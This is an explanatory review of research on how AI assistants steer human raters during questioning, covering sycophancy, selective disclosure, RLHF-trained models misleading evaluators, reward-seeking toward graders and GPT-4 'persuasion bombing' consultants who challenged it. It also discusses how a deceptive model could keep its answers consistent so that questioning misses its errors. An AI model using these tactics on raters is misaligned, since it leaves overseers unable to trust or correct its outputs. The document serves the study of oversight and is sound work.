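# How an AI Assistant Can Steer a Human Rater During Questioning

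## How raters question an assistant, and how steering is measured

Companies that build AI language models rely on people, called raters, to judge what the models write. A rater may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check whether a statement is true. Developers use these judgments to train models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with that predictor. If raters keep approving a certain kind of error, training rewards the model for making it. The judgments also help developers decide whether a model is accurate and safe enough to use.

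AI systems now supply part of this feedback. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the balance between human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown. Some developers have models apply principles that people wrote, or train models as critics. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists both methods. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that even a developer who switched entirely to AI raters might still need human judgments to train and check them.

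Rating is getting harder for people as AI outputs grow longer and more technical. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the human rater as fast becoming the weak link. In the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues, an AI checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of sentences, while the average unaided rater was right on 75.1%, so it makes sense to give raters that help. The field of scalable oversight studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves, and its simplest proposal is to let the rater talk to an AI assistant before deciding. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, write that people in such a conversation can draw out facts they lack, ask the same thing several times to see whether the answers agree,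 and weigh the results with their own judgment.

A static critique is a fixed written assessment that the rater reads and cannot question. Every reader gets the same words, so a researcher can check them all in advance. In a conversation, the answers depend on the questions the rater chooses to ask. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a dialogue differs from a static fact-check because it can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. This can clear up a real confusion, but it can also make a bad answer more convincing to that person. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with AI advice, which came with either a dashboard of explanations or a chat interface. Both groups relied too heavily on the advice, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. They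 think this is probably because people who can explore explanations come to feel they understand more than they do.

### When a change of mind counts as steering

An assistant steers a rater when the rater's verdict moves toward the assistant's answer by more than the evidence supplied warrants. A change of verdict alone doesn't show steering, because a rater with a good assistant should change their mind often. For example, a rater who reverses a verdict after reading an encyclopedia entry the assistant pointed to is better informed, while one who reverses it because the assistant sounded sure has been steered, even if the new verdict is right.

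Steering is similar to manipulation but broader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the listener's ability to reason. An assistant can also steer a rater without intending to, for example by fluently stating something it mistakenly believes.

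An assistant can steer a rater in at least four ways. Suppose a rater has to check the claim that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics. The claim is false because her second prize, in 1911, was for chemistry.

- Agreement with a leading question: the rater asks "Both were in physics, right?" and the assistant says yes.
- Confident error: the rater asks neutrally which fields the prizes were in, and the assistant replies "physics, both times" without a sign of doubt.
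- Selective disclosure: the assistant mentions her 1903 physics prize, her physics post at the Sorbonne and her second Nobel Prize, all of them real, and leaves out chemistry.
- Anchoring: the assistant first calls the claim accurate and later corrects itself, but the rater, still held by the first answer, marks the claim "mostly accurate".

Sycophancy underlies the first route. Lambert describes it as agreeing too readily with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, at the expense of truth. Selective disclosure is the hardest to catch, because checking each sentence turns up nothing wrong. Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of it in one condition, where they gave a model a hidden goal and told it to pursue that goal without inventing anything or deceiving anyone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people who began with weak beliefs shifted most after answers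 of medium confidence, so a more confident tone does not always move people further.

### Accuracy, over-reliance and log-odds

Overall accuracy can mislead badly as a measure of how raters do with an assistant, because gains on some items can hide losses on others. It is more useful to report raters' accuracy separately for the items the assistant got right and those it got wrong. Shi and colleagues did this with 3,957 items drawn from safety-related tasks. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, in random order. The overall accuracy of the majority verdict of three raters barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the items it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The comparison is observational,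 so the assistant may not have caused the whole drop.

Wrong suggestions from an AI do not always make raters less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on items where the AI was least confident. Showing raters two candidate answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

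Researchers define over-reliance in two ways. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts every case in which a person accepts incorrect advice. Jain and colleagues instead ask whether raters do worse with the assistant than without it on the items where the assistant is wrong. The second definition is better for judging an assistant, because a rater who would have believed the false claim anyway is no worse off when the assistant confirms it. Jain and colleagues concede that their definition has a weakness, since an assistant can reach the wrong verdict and still show the rater sound evidence.

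Right-or-wrong verdicts also don't show how sure the rater is. Some experimenters therefore ask raters for a probability before and after the conversation and compare the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has about 1.10 and 90% about 2.20. Under Bayes' rule, the standard for how a rational person revises a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026). Log-odds are convenient because they turn this multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence warrants the same shift wherever the rater starts.

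### How far a rater should move

Take an assistant about which the rater knows one thing, that it is right 75% of the time, on true and false claims alike. It calls a claim true. It would do so with probability 0.75 if the claim were true and 0.25 if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the warranted shift is

ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

A rater who began at 50% should end at 75%, and one who began at 20% should end at about 43%. A much larger shift needs a further reason, such as a source the rater has opened and read.

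The 1.10 figure is correct if the assistant's errors are independent of what the rater knows, but often they aren't, because people and models get the same hard questions wrong. Suppose a rater is right on 60% of the claims the assistant gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong. Agreement then justifies a shift of only about 0.90, since the rater and assistant tend to be wrong together, while disagreement justifies about 1.30. A researcher who applies 1.10 to every claim will underestimate steering when the two agree and overestimate it when they disagree.

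*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this textbook case. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine or the invented language Lojban, first alone and then after a free-form conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. On average, people moved toward that answer by 1.33 in log-odds, somewhat more than ln 3 (about 1.10). The excess is weak evidence of steering, because the conversations also gave people facts and arguments, and people knew only that the model was correct most of the time. It is more informative to separate the cases where the model was right, in which people moved by 1.51, from those where it was wrong, in which they moved by 0.80. They could tell the difference to some extent, but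 still became more confident in false answers.

People can also move too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated from photographs the chance that someone was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time, but people's accuracy rose only from 61.8% to 66.2%, so they would have done much better by copying it. Half the participants had been given the AI's error rates, which imply that someone at 45% should rise by about 24 percentage points on hearing "over 21". People near 45% moved by about 8. But those who started below 10% went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, when the error rates justified a rise to only about 7%. Some of that increase may be sensible, since people who report near-certainty are often overconfident and the AI's disagreement is a reason to be less sure.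 The other half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's reliability, so there is no single correct shift for them.

An average shift can also combine people who moved a long way with people who did not move at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which people reported how accurate they expected an AI to be, and found that 67.3% of the changes were exactly zero. Those were beliefs about the AI, not verdicts on its claims, but the same could easily happen with verdicts. A modest mean would then hide a minority whose verdicts the assistant had completely changed.

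### One hundred claims

An invented example shows the measures together. A rater checks 100 claims with an assistant that is right about 75 of them. Alone, the rater judges 55% of the claims correctly, both among those the assistant gets right and among those it gets wrong. After talking with the assistant, the rater accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 30% of its wrong ones.

| Correct verdicts | Assistant right (75 claims) | Assistant wrong (25 claims) | All 100 |
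|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 41.25 (55%) | 13.75 (55%) | 55 |
| Rater after talking | 67.5 (90%) | 7.5 (30%) | 75 |
| Rater who always accepts | 75 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 75 |

The conversation raised the rater's overall accuracy by 20 points to 75%, but the rater would have scored the same by accepting every answer without questioning the assistant. Accuracy on the claims the assistant got wrong fell from 55% to 30%, which is over-reliance. If the rater had kept the original 55% on those claims while accepting 90% of the right answers, overall accuracy would have been just over 81%.

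Low accuracy on the assistant's errors shows that the rater has stopped working as an independent check, but it does not by itself show steering. If the rater is only 55% sure of each verdict, the warranted shift of ln 3 is enough to move them to the assistant's answer every time, even when they began on the other side. A perfectly rational rater with no other evidence would therefore catch none of the errors. Showing that the assistant pushed the rater too far requires the log-odds and some account of what evidence the conversation supplied.

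The people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues scored close to the invented rater. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, slightly below the model's 75%. When the model's own answer was wrong, they reached the correct verdict in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. That figure may overstate how well they resisted the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation.

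Researchers and developers can draw three different conclusions from results like these. One is that questioning protects the rater, because follow-up questions expose contradictions and gaps that a fixed critique would miss. Another is that questioning gives the assistant influence, because each turn is another chance to reassure the rater, and the rater's wording reveals which answer would be welcome. The third is that a rater needs an opposing assistant to point out what the first one got wrong or left out. The disagreement is about whether raters' own questions shape the answers they get, whether raters can tell a confident error from a correct answer, and whether the risk grows as models become more persuasive.

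## The view that questioning protects the rater

A rater who can question the assistant can ask what supports a doubtful claim, request the facts before hearing any conclusion, and repeat a question in different words. The case for questioning assumes only that false answers are harder to sustain than true ones when someone keeps asking, so it can hold even if the assistant is dishonest or not very accurate. Cross-examination in court is usually defended on the same grounds.

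One transcript that Bowman and colleagues published shows how this can work. A participant had to classify a clause in a land deed that limited later owners to houses on plots of at least two acres. The options were an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment and a negative covenant. The assistant first called the clause a "restrictive covenant", which was not on the list. The participant cleared the conversation, asked what each kind of covenant was, and then asked which kind a limit on plot size would be. The assistant chose the negative covenant. The participant also asked about easements, cleared the conversation again, and asked the whole question with all four options. The assistant again chose the negative covenant, which was correct.

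The definitions helped the participant judge the conclusion, while clearing the conversation removed the model's record of its earlier answer. A language model bases each reply on everything said so far, so an early mistake tends to shape later answers, and the researchers warned participants that the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself. After a reset, a model picking at random among four options will repeat its first pick only about one time in four, whereas a model that has learned the answer will repeat it nearly every time. Matching answers from separate conversations are therefore some evidence that the model has learned the answer, and conflicting answers are a clear warning that it may not have.

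### The sandwiching experiment

The best evidence for this view is the experiment those transcripts come from. It follows a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. The ordinary people are in roughly the position of a future rater overseeing a model that knows more than the rater does, except that here the experts can check whether they succeeded.

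Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about stories and articles of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant to find what they needed. The assistant was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, trained on human feedback to be helpful in conversation.

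The researchers hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply, so the researchers excluded one person from each group who did too well alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), leaving eight people in the results.

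| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same people, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The "best method" had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a second model scored highest. People who questioned the model beat this method by about ten points on both tasks, and all eight scored above 71%. If they had just accepted whatever the model told them, they should have scored about the same as the model.

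According to their notes, participants working on MMLU learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust long chains of reasoning, especially arithmetic. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each. One participant felt that this left the assistant less room to invent context to make its answer persuasive. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. This is a better check than cross-examination because the story is independent of the assistant. Even a paraphrase often contained a name or an object they could search for.

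People's average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU, where their accuracy was only 75%, and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the weighted vote's confidence was at its highest, 99%, it was right on 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions. So the conversations made people more accurate on MMLU but worse at telling which of their answers were wrong.

The task was probably easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could find out which techniques worked. A rater checking claims that nobody has verified gets no such feedback and can't easily learn when to stop trusting the assistant. The researchers showed the answers to encourage people to experiment, but participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues concluded that plain conversation was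 not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

The scores alone don't show that cross-examination produced the gain. In a 2026 AAAI paper, Recchia and colleagues counted the messages each participant sent. On MMLU, participants who reached the correct answer had sent 4.52 messages on average, while those who reached a wrong one had sent 5.60. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who sent no messages did best. People who reset the conversation did worse than those who didn't, although resetting was supposed to be one of the good techniques.

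Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and Recchia and colleagues found a larger gap in that data, 3.61 messages versus 5.80. On QuALITY, they found no difference in the original data (4.53 versus 4.54) and no significant difference in the repeat.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" suggests that many MMLU participants followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Someone who knows the answer needs few messages or none. The rule would have been little use on QuALITY, because nobody could know the answer to a question about a story they hadn't had time to read.

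The correlation between longer conversations and wrong answers is weak evidence that questioning harms accuracy. People ask more about hard questions and also get them wrong more often, so the correlation would appear even if every message helped. The evidence from resets has the same problem, since participants are more likely to start again after a reply that looked suspicious. Participants in each group worked through the same questions, so one could compare long and short conversations about each one, but the reported tests pool all 399 MMLU attempts.

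A rough calculation makes the simple rule more plausible than the correlation does. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. Scoring 57.2% alone then means that they know a share x of the answers, where

x + (1 − x)/4 = 0.572, so x ≈ 0.43.

If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of them, their expected score is

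0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

Participants scored 75.4%, and the calculated figure is this close partly by luck. People and models tend to find the same questions hard, which would lower the figure, while using the model's best score of 65.6% would raise it to about 80%. But the calculation does show that people could have reached the observed score without catching any errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72% or 77%, depending on the model score used. It is less informative there because participants can't spend the same five minutes both skimming for answers and questioning the assistant.

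The rule also helps less as models improve. A rater who follows it improves on the model's answers only when the rater knows the answer and the model is wrong. If the model's errors are unrelated to what the rater knows, this happens on about 18% of questions when the model is right 57% of the time, about 7% when it is right 84% of the time (the MMLU score of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024), and less than 1% when it is right 98% of the time. On harder questions, the rater will know fewer of the answers. Where the rater doesn't know the answer, a rater following the rule accepts all of the model's errors, and those are the errors that oversight most needs to catch.

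The data in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) fit this prediction fairly well. Several hundred people answered MMLU questions by chatting with either GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The figures here are for people who used the chat without first attempting the question themselves.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
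|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

People using GPT-4o did significantly worse in maths and physics than the model alone. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone, except on the moral scenarios, where they scored far higher. People also answer those questions well unaided (79% in the Llama group), so they may have ignored the model when they knew better.

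The chats still helped people. Among those who first answered alone, conversation corrected 54% of the wrong answers and made 10% of the right ones wrong. Much of the shortfall with GPT-4o arose because people never received the right answer, not because they rejected it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. The model had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them. Often the person had left out something the model needed, such as a number in a maths problem. The researchers had disabled copy and paste, so this problem should affect a real rater less, since they can paste in the whole item.

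### Questions that people could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment on law, medicine and Lojban, described earlier, tested what conversation adds when people have little knowledge of their own. People alone did barely better than a coin flip. The researchers taught participants the techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended: ask for specific facts, test each option separately, reset and compare. A quiz checked that they had understood. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up elsewhere.

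Half of the participants went straight into the conversation. They finished with 69% correct, significantly below the 75% that the model scored when asked directly. The other half first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. They finished with 73% correct, which was not significantly different from the model's score or the first group's.

People reached the correct verdict on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, but they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right answers. Even on the 192 questions, they did worse than someone flipping a coin, who would have got about 96 right.

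The probabilities people reported are more favorable to questioning. The shift was 1.51 when the model was right, above the warranted 1.10, and 0.80 when it was wrong, below it, so the conversations gave people information about whether the model was right. Compared with what the warranted shift would have produced, people's odds on the model's answer were about 1.5 times as high when it was right and about a quarter lower when it was wrong.

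That is still a small correction. A person who began at 50% and moved by 0.80 would end up 69% sure of a false answer. Good cross-examination should have pushed that figure below 50%.

Reading arguments for both sides first made people more cautious. They moved toward the model's answer by 1.07 on average, almost exactly the warranted amount, while people who went straight into conversation moved by 1.60. Those who read the arguments first also did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

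The second experiment involved no conversation, so it did not test questioning. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read a fixed answer written by GPT-4 (a 2023 version, right on 75% of the questions), and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the freelancers also received a list of six points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

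The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. People's confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their explanations suggest this happened because many took a failure to find anything against the model as support for it. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

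Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A small rise would have been reasonable. If 20 minutes of searching would turn up a contradiction in, say, one in five cases where the model is wrong, and never where it is right, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the model's favour, a shift of only 0.22 in log-odds. In these subjects, a search probably wouldn't have exposed an error, and people who assume it would have will shift much further than that. The AI-written lists didn't help much with this. Experts judged only 39% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

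Another group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen one. The group is tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer lowered anyone's score. But it gives no sign that starting from a fairly accurate model's answer helped.

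A defender of questioning can fairly object that this experiment tested static advice. The participants could not ask GPT-4 what it meant or catch it in a contradiction, and they read its conclusion before they had any facts, an order Bowman's participants had learned to avoid. But the experiment does undermine the hope that a rater who starts from a wrong answer will correct it simply by working longer on the problem.

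### Errors that contradictions expose

The strongest evidence for the view in these experiments comes from the 72 cases where people got the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the correct answer. In another 12, the person's correct answer was not due to the conversation: four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one had consulted an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful from the model.

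In the remaining 40 cases, questioning protected the rater, as its defenders say it does. People got the model to contradict itself and stopped trusting it, worked out the answer by combining pieces from several replies, or did both. They were recruited online, had no expertise in the subject, and had seven minutes per question. These cases are about a fifth of the model's 192 errors, far too few for questioning to be a safeguard but more than one would expect if it were useless.

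Other evidence suggests that contradictions help people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in those explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers. Clickable sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, and they made people more willing to accept correct ones.

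But checking for contradictions can't expose a model whose wrong answers are consistent. In one transcript from Bowman and colleagues, the question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer, according to the answer key, was authoritarian. The participant used the recommended technique, asking about two of the options as true-or-false questions in fresh conversations. The assistant answered "false" for laissez-faire leadership, adding that the democratic groups had been the most productive. It also answered "false" for authoritarian leadership, and the participant incorrectly chose democratic.

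The two replies contradicted each other. One ranked laissez-faire leadership last and authoritarian leadership in the middle, while the other called authoritarian leadership the least effective. But both counted against the correct answer, so even a participant who noticed the conflict had little reason to choose that answer. Checking for consistency works well when the model is guessing, but if it has learned something false, asking again will mostly produce the same falsehood. A rater who takes the repetition as confirmation will then become more confident.

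Errors of this kind may not go away as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They compared nine sizes of the 2024 models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated questioning therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

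They also tested an automatic detector that flags an answer as suspect when repeated answers differ. They scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is chance. The detector scored between 82% and 92% on inconsistent errors, but only between 36% and 54% on self-consistent ones. A human questioner has more ways to find an error than the detector, which only repeats the same question. A person can ask about the premises, the definitions or what would follow if the answer were true. A model may repeat a false conclusion every time and still give facts that don't fit it. A rater can also ask a different model. A large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

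A model that was trying to deceive the rater would be even harder to catch, since it could deliberately keep its answers consistent. Recchia and colleagues expect simple searches for contradictions to fail against such a model. They also point out that their most successful participant held long exchanges that led GPT-3.5 to reconsider its first answer, and did not really uncover falsehoods. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 that person's conversations to imitate, its accuracy on other questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. This is a benefit of questioning, but newer models that already reason at length before they answer have less to gain from it.

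Few experiments have used recent models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that people's accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75% with a single Claude Opus 4.5 adviser. However, unlike an ordinary assistant, that adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

To show that questioning protects the rater, an experiment would need questions that people can't answer alone and a current model whose errors are mostly consistent. It would randomly assign raters either to question the model or to read a fixed answer from it, without telling them during the experiment which verdicts were correct. The questioners would have to reject more of the model's wrong answers than the readers did. They would also have to beat the model alone, by gaining more correct verdicts from rejecting wrong answers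 than they lost from rejecting right ones. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, questioners gained 72 and lost about 100. The nearest existing comparison is also discouraging. It comes from experiments that Khan and colleagues ran in 2024, in which advisers argued for assigned answers. According to Recchia and colleagues, those experiments found little difference between advisers whom the judge could question and advisers whose case was fixed.

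## The view that questioning gives the assistant influence

A rater who questions an assistant is in a weaker position than a lawyer who cross-examines a witness. The lawyer usually knows the case well and can insist on short answers, whereas the assistant often knows more about the subject than the rater and decides how much to write. People who hold this view expect questioning to increase the assistant's influence more than it helps the rater find errors.

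They argue first that an assistant can often tell from a rater's questions what the rater doubts, whereas the writer of a static critique has to guess. In the earlier example, the false claim is that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics. A rater who asks "Did she share the 1903 prize?" is probably not thinking about the field of the second prize. A rater who asks "Wasn't one of them for discovering radium?" is close to finding the mistake.

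The assistant can then tailor its reply to the rater's doubt. Suppose a false claim raises one of five doubts in each rater, and each doubt is equally common. A fixed defence with room to answer two of them will reassure at most 40% of raters. An assistant that first learns each rater's doubt can answer that doubt every time, in fewer words.

An assistant can fit its replies to a rater's doubts whether its claim is true or false, so conversation can make it more convincing in either case. This can raise raters' overall accuracy even while making them worse at catching the assistant's errors. Suppose conversation makes raters 20 percentage points more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. With an assistant that is right on 75 of 100 claims, they gain 15 correct verdicts and lose 5, for a net gain of 10. With one that is right on 95, they gain 19 and lose 1, for a net gain of 18.

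The assistant also controls the length and presentation of its replies. A rater who has time to check three statements, picked at random, has a 60% chance of checking the one false statement in a reply of five statements, but only a 15% chance in a reply of twenty. Models tend to write a lot. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It also used more long words, agreed with people more often and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, but that advantage would matter less in a rating session, where the rater's own questions supply much of that information.

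Raters have some control over how much an assistant says. They can ask for one fact at a time, as Bowman's participants did, or tell the assistant to answer in a sentence. Framing is harder to control. An assistant can admit a mistake, call it minor and repeat its conclusion, and a rater who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell whether the mistake was minor.

### Training on approval

Training can produce an assistant like this without anyone intending it. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so a habit that makes errors harder to notice can earn as much reward as being right.

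*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem with small models of the time. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and compared answers from before and after RLHF. The training made answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on QuALITY's story questions and about 18 points on programming problems.

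In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. If the grader is a human rater who approves of an answer once reassured, this tendency could lead a model to reassure the rater.

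Neither experiment let raters question the model, so the results show a pressure to give convincing answers in general, not to use a conversation to convince. The pressure could also give the user influence over the model, since a model can win approval by giving way when a user objects.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The most detailed observations of an assistant being challenged come from a field study at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues describe in their working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh summarises the findings in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers teaches.

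In May and June 2023, the consultants worked on a case about a fictional clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children. They received interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a memo of 500 to 750 words, recommending one brand to invest in to increase revenue. They could use GPT-4 as they liked. The researchers chose the task because they expected GPT-4 to handle it badly.

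They logged the conversations and looked for attempts to validate the model's work, in which a consultant checked a fact, pointed out an inconsistency or disagreed outright. They then sorted the model's replies into 14 persuasive tactics, which they grouped under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- Credibility (ethos): the model apologised for an error while treating it as minor, displayed its calculations, or shifted the blame, for example by telling a consultant that they had not provided any financial data.
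- Logic (logos): it added comparisons and precise-looking figures, or recast its analysis so that the same conclusion followed.
- Emotion (pathos): it praised the consultant's judgment, copied their wording and wrote about the work as something "we" were doing.

According to Walsh, the replies escalated in three stages. When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 restated it with more statistics and supporting information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, mentions large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not asked for. If the consultant pressed further, the model apologised, flattered them and promised to be careful and transparent, but kept its conclusion. If the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call the whole pattern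 "persuasion bombing".

Accounts of the study give two different sizes, which both appear to be correct, for different groups. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh describes a companion study of 244 BCG consultants who did the same three-brand task with GPT-4. The 72 are those who tried to validate what the model told them, which would be 30% of the 244.

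The 4,339 prompts probably came from the larger group of 244 people. If 72 people had sent them all, each would have averaged about 60 in an hour, or one a minute, while also reading the case and writing a memo. Among 244 people, the average is about 18. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) fits better with this lower average, since it reports nearly 5,000 interactions among the 244.

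There is much less evidence about challenges than the figure of 4,339 prompts suggests. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells AI courses to professionals, reports 132 validation attempts, fewer than two on average for each of the 72 consultants. An attempt may have covered several messages, but if most consultants challenged the model only once or twice, the evidence for the later stages of escalation must come from a few long conversations.

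### Whether the consultants were persuaded

A reply can use a persuasive tactic without persuading anyone, so coding GPT-4's replies doesn't measure steering. Evidence about the consultants' verdicts comes from the companion study, in which Candelon and colleagues sorted people by how they worked. About 60% kept up a dialogue with GPT-4, challenging its output and asking it to check itself. Another 14% used it for specific subtasks and kept control of the analysis, and 27% handed over most of the work.

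People who used GPT-4 selectively were the most likely to recommend the correct brand. Those who talked with it continuously did worse, and some accepted a wrong answer after asking the model to check it and reading its confident justification. The selective users asked narrower questions. Walsh gives the example of asking for the formula for compound annual growth. An assistant has little room to promote its preferred brand when answering a question like that.

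However, the consultants chose how they worked, so the more accurate group may have contained better analysts. People who already understood the case would also have had less reason to discuss it with GPT-4.

In the larger experiment's randomised comparison, consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it. So GPT-4 misled people on this task, but that doesn't show that conversation was responsible. A single memo written by GPT-4 might have misled them just as much, and more than a quarter of the consultants who used GPT-4 mostly accepted what it produced.

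### Objections to the BCG study

Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023. The three stages describe how one version of GPT-4 behaved, and developers have replaced it several times since. The study therefore shows that an assistant can respond to checking by arguing harder, but not how often current assistants do so.

He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. Graders agreed more than 95% of the time about whether a memo gave the expected recommendation, but this shows only that they could apply the answer key consistently. An experienced consultant might still defend another brand. If the key is debatable, some replies that the researchers treated as defending an error were defending a reasonable opinion.

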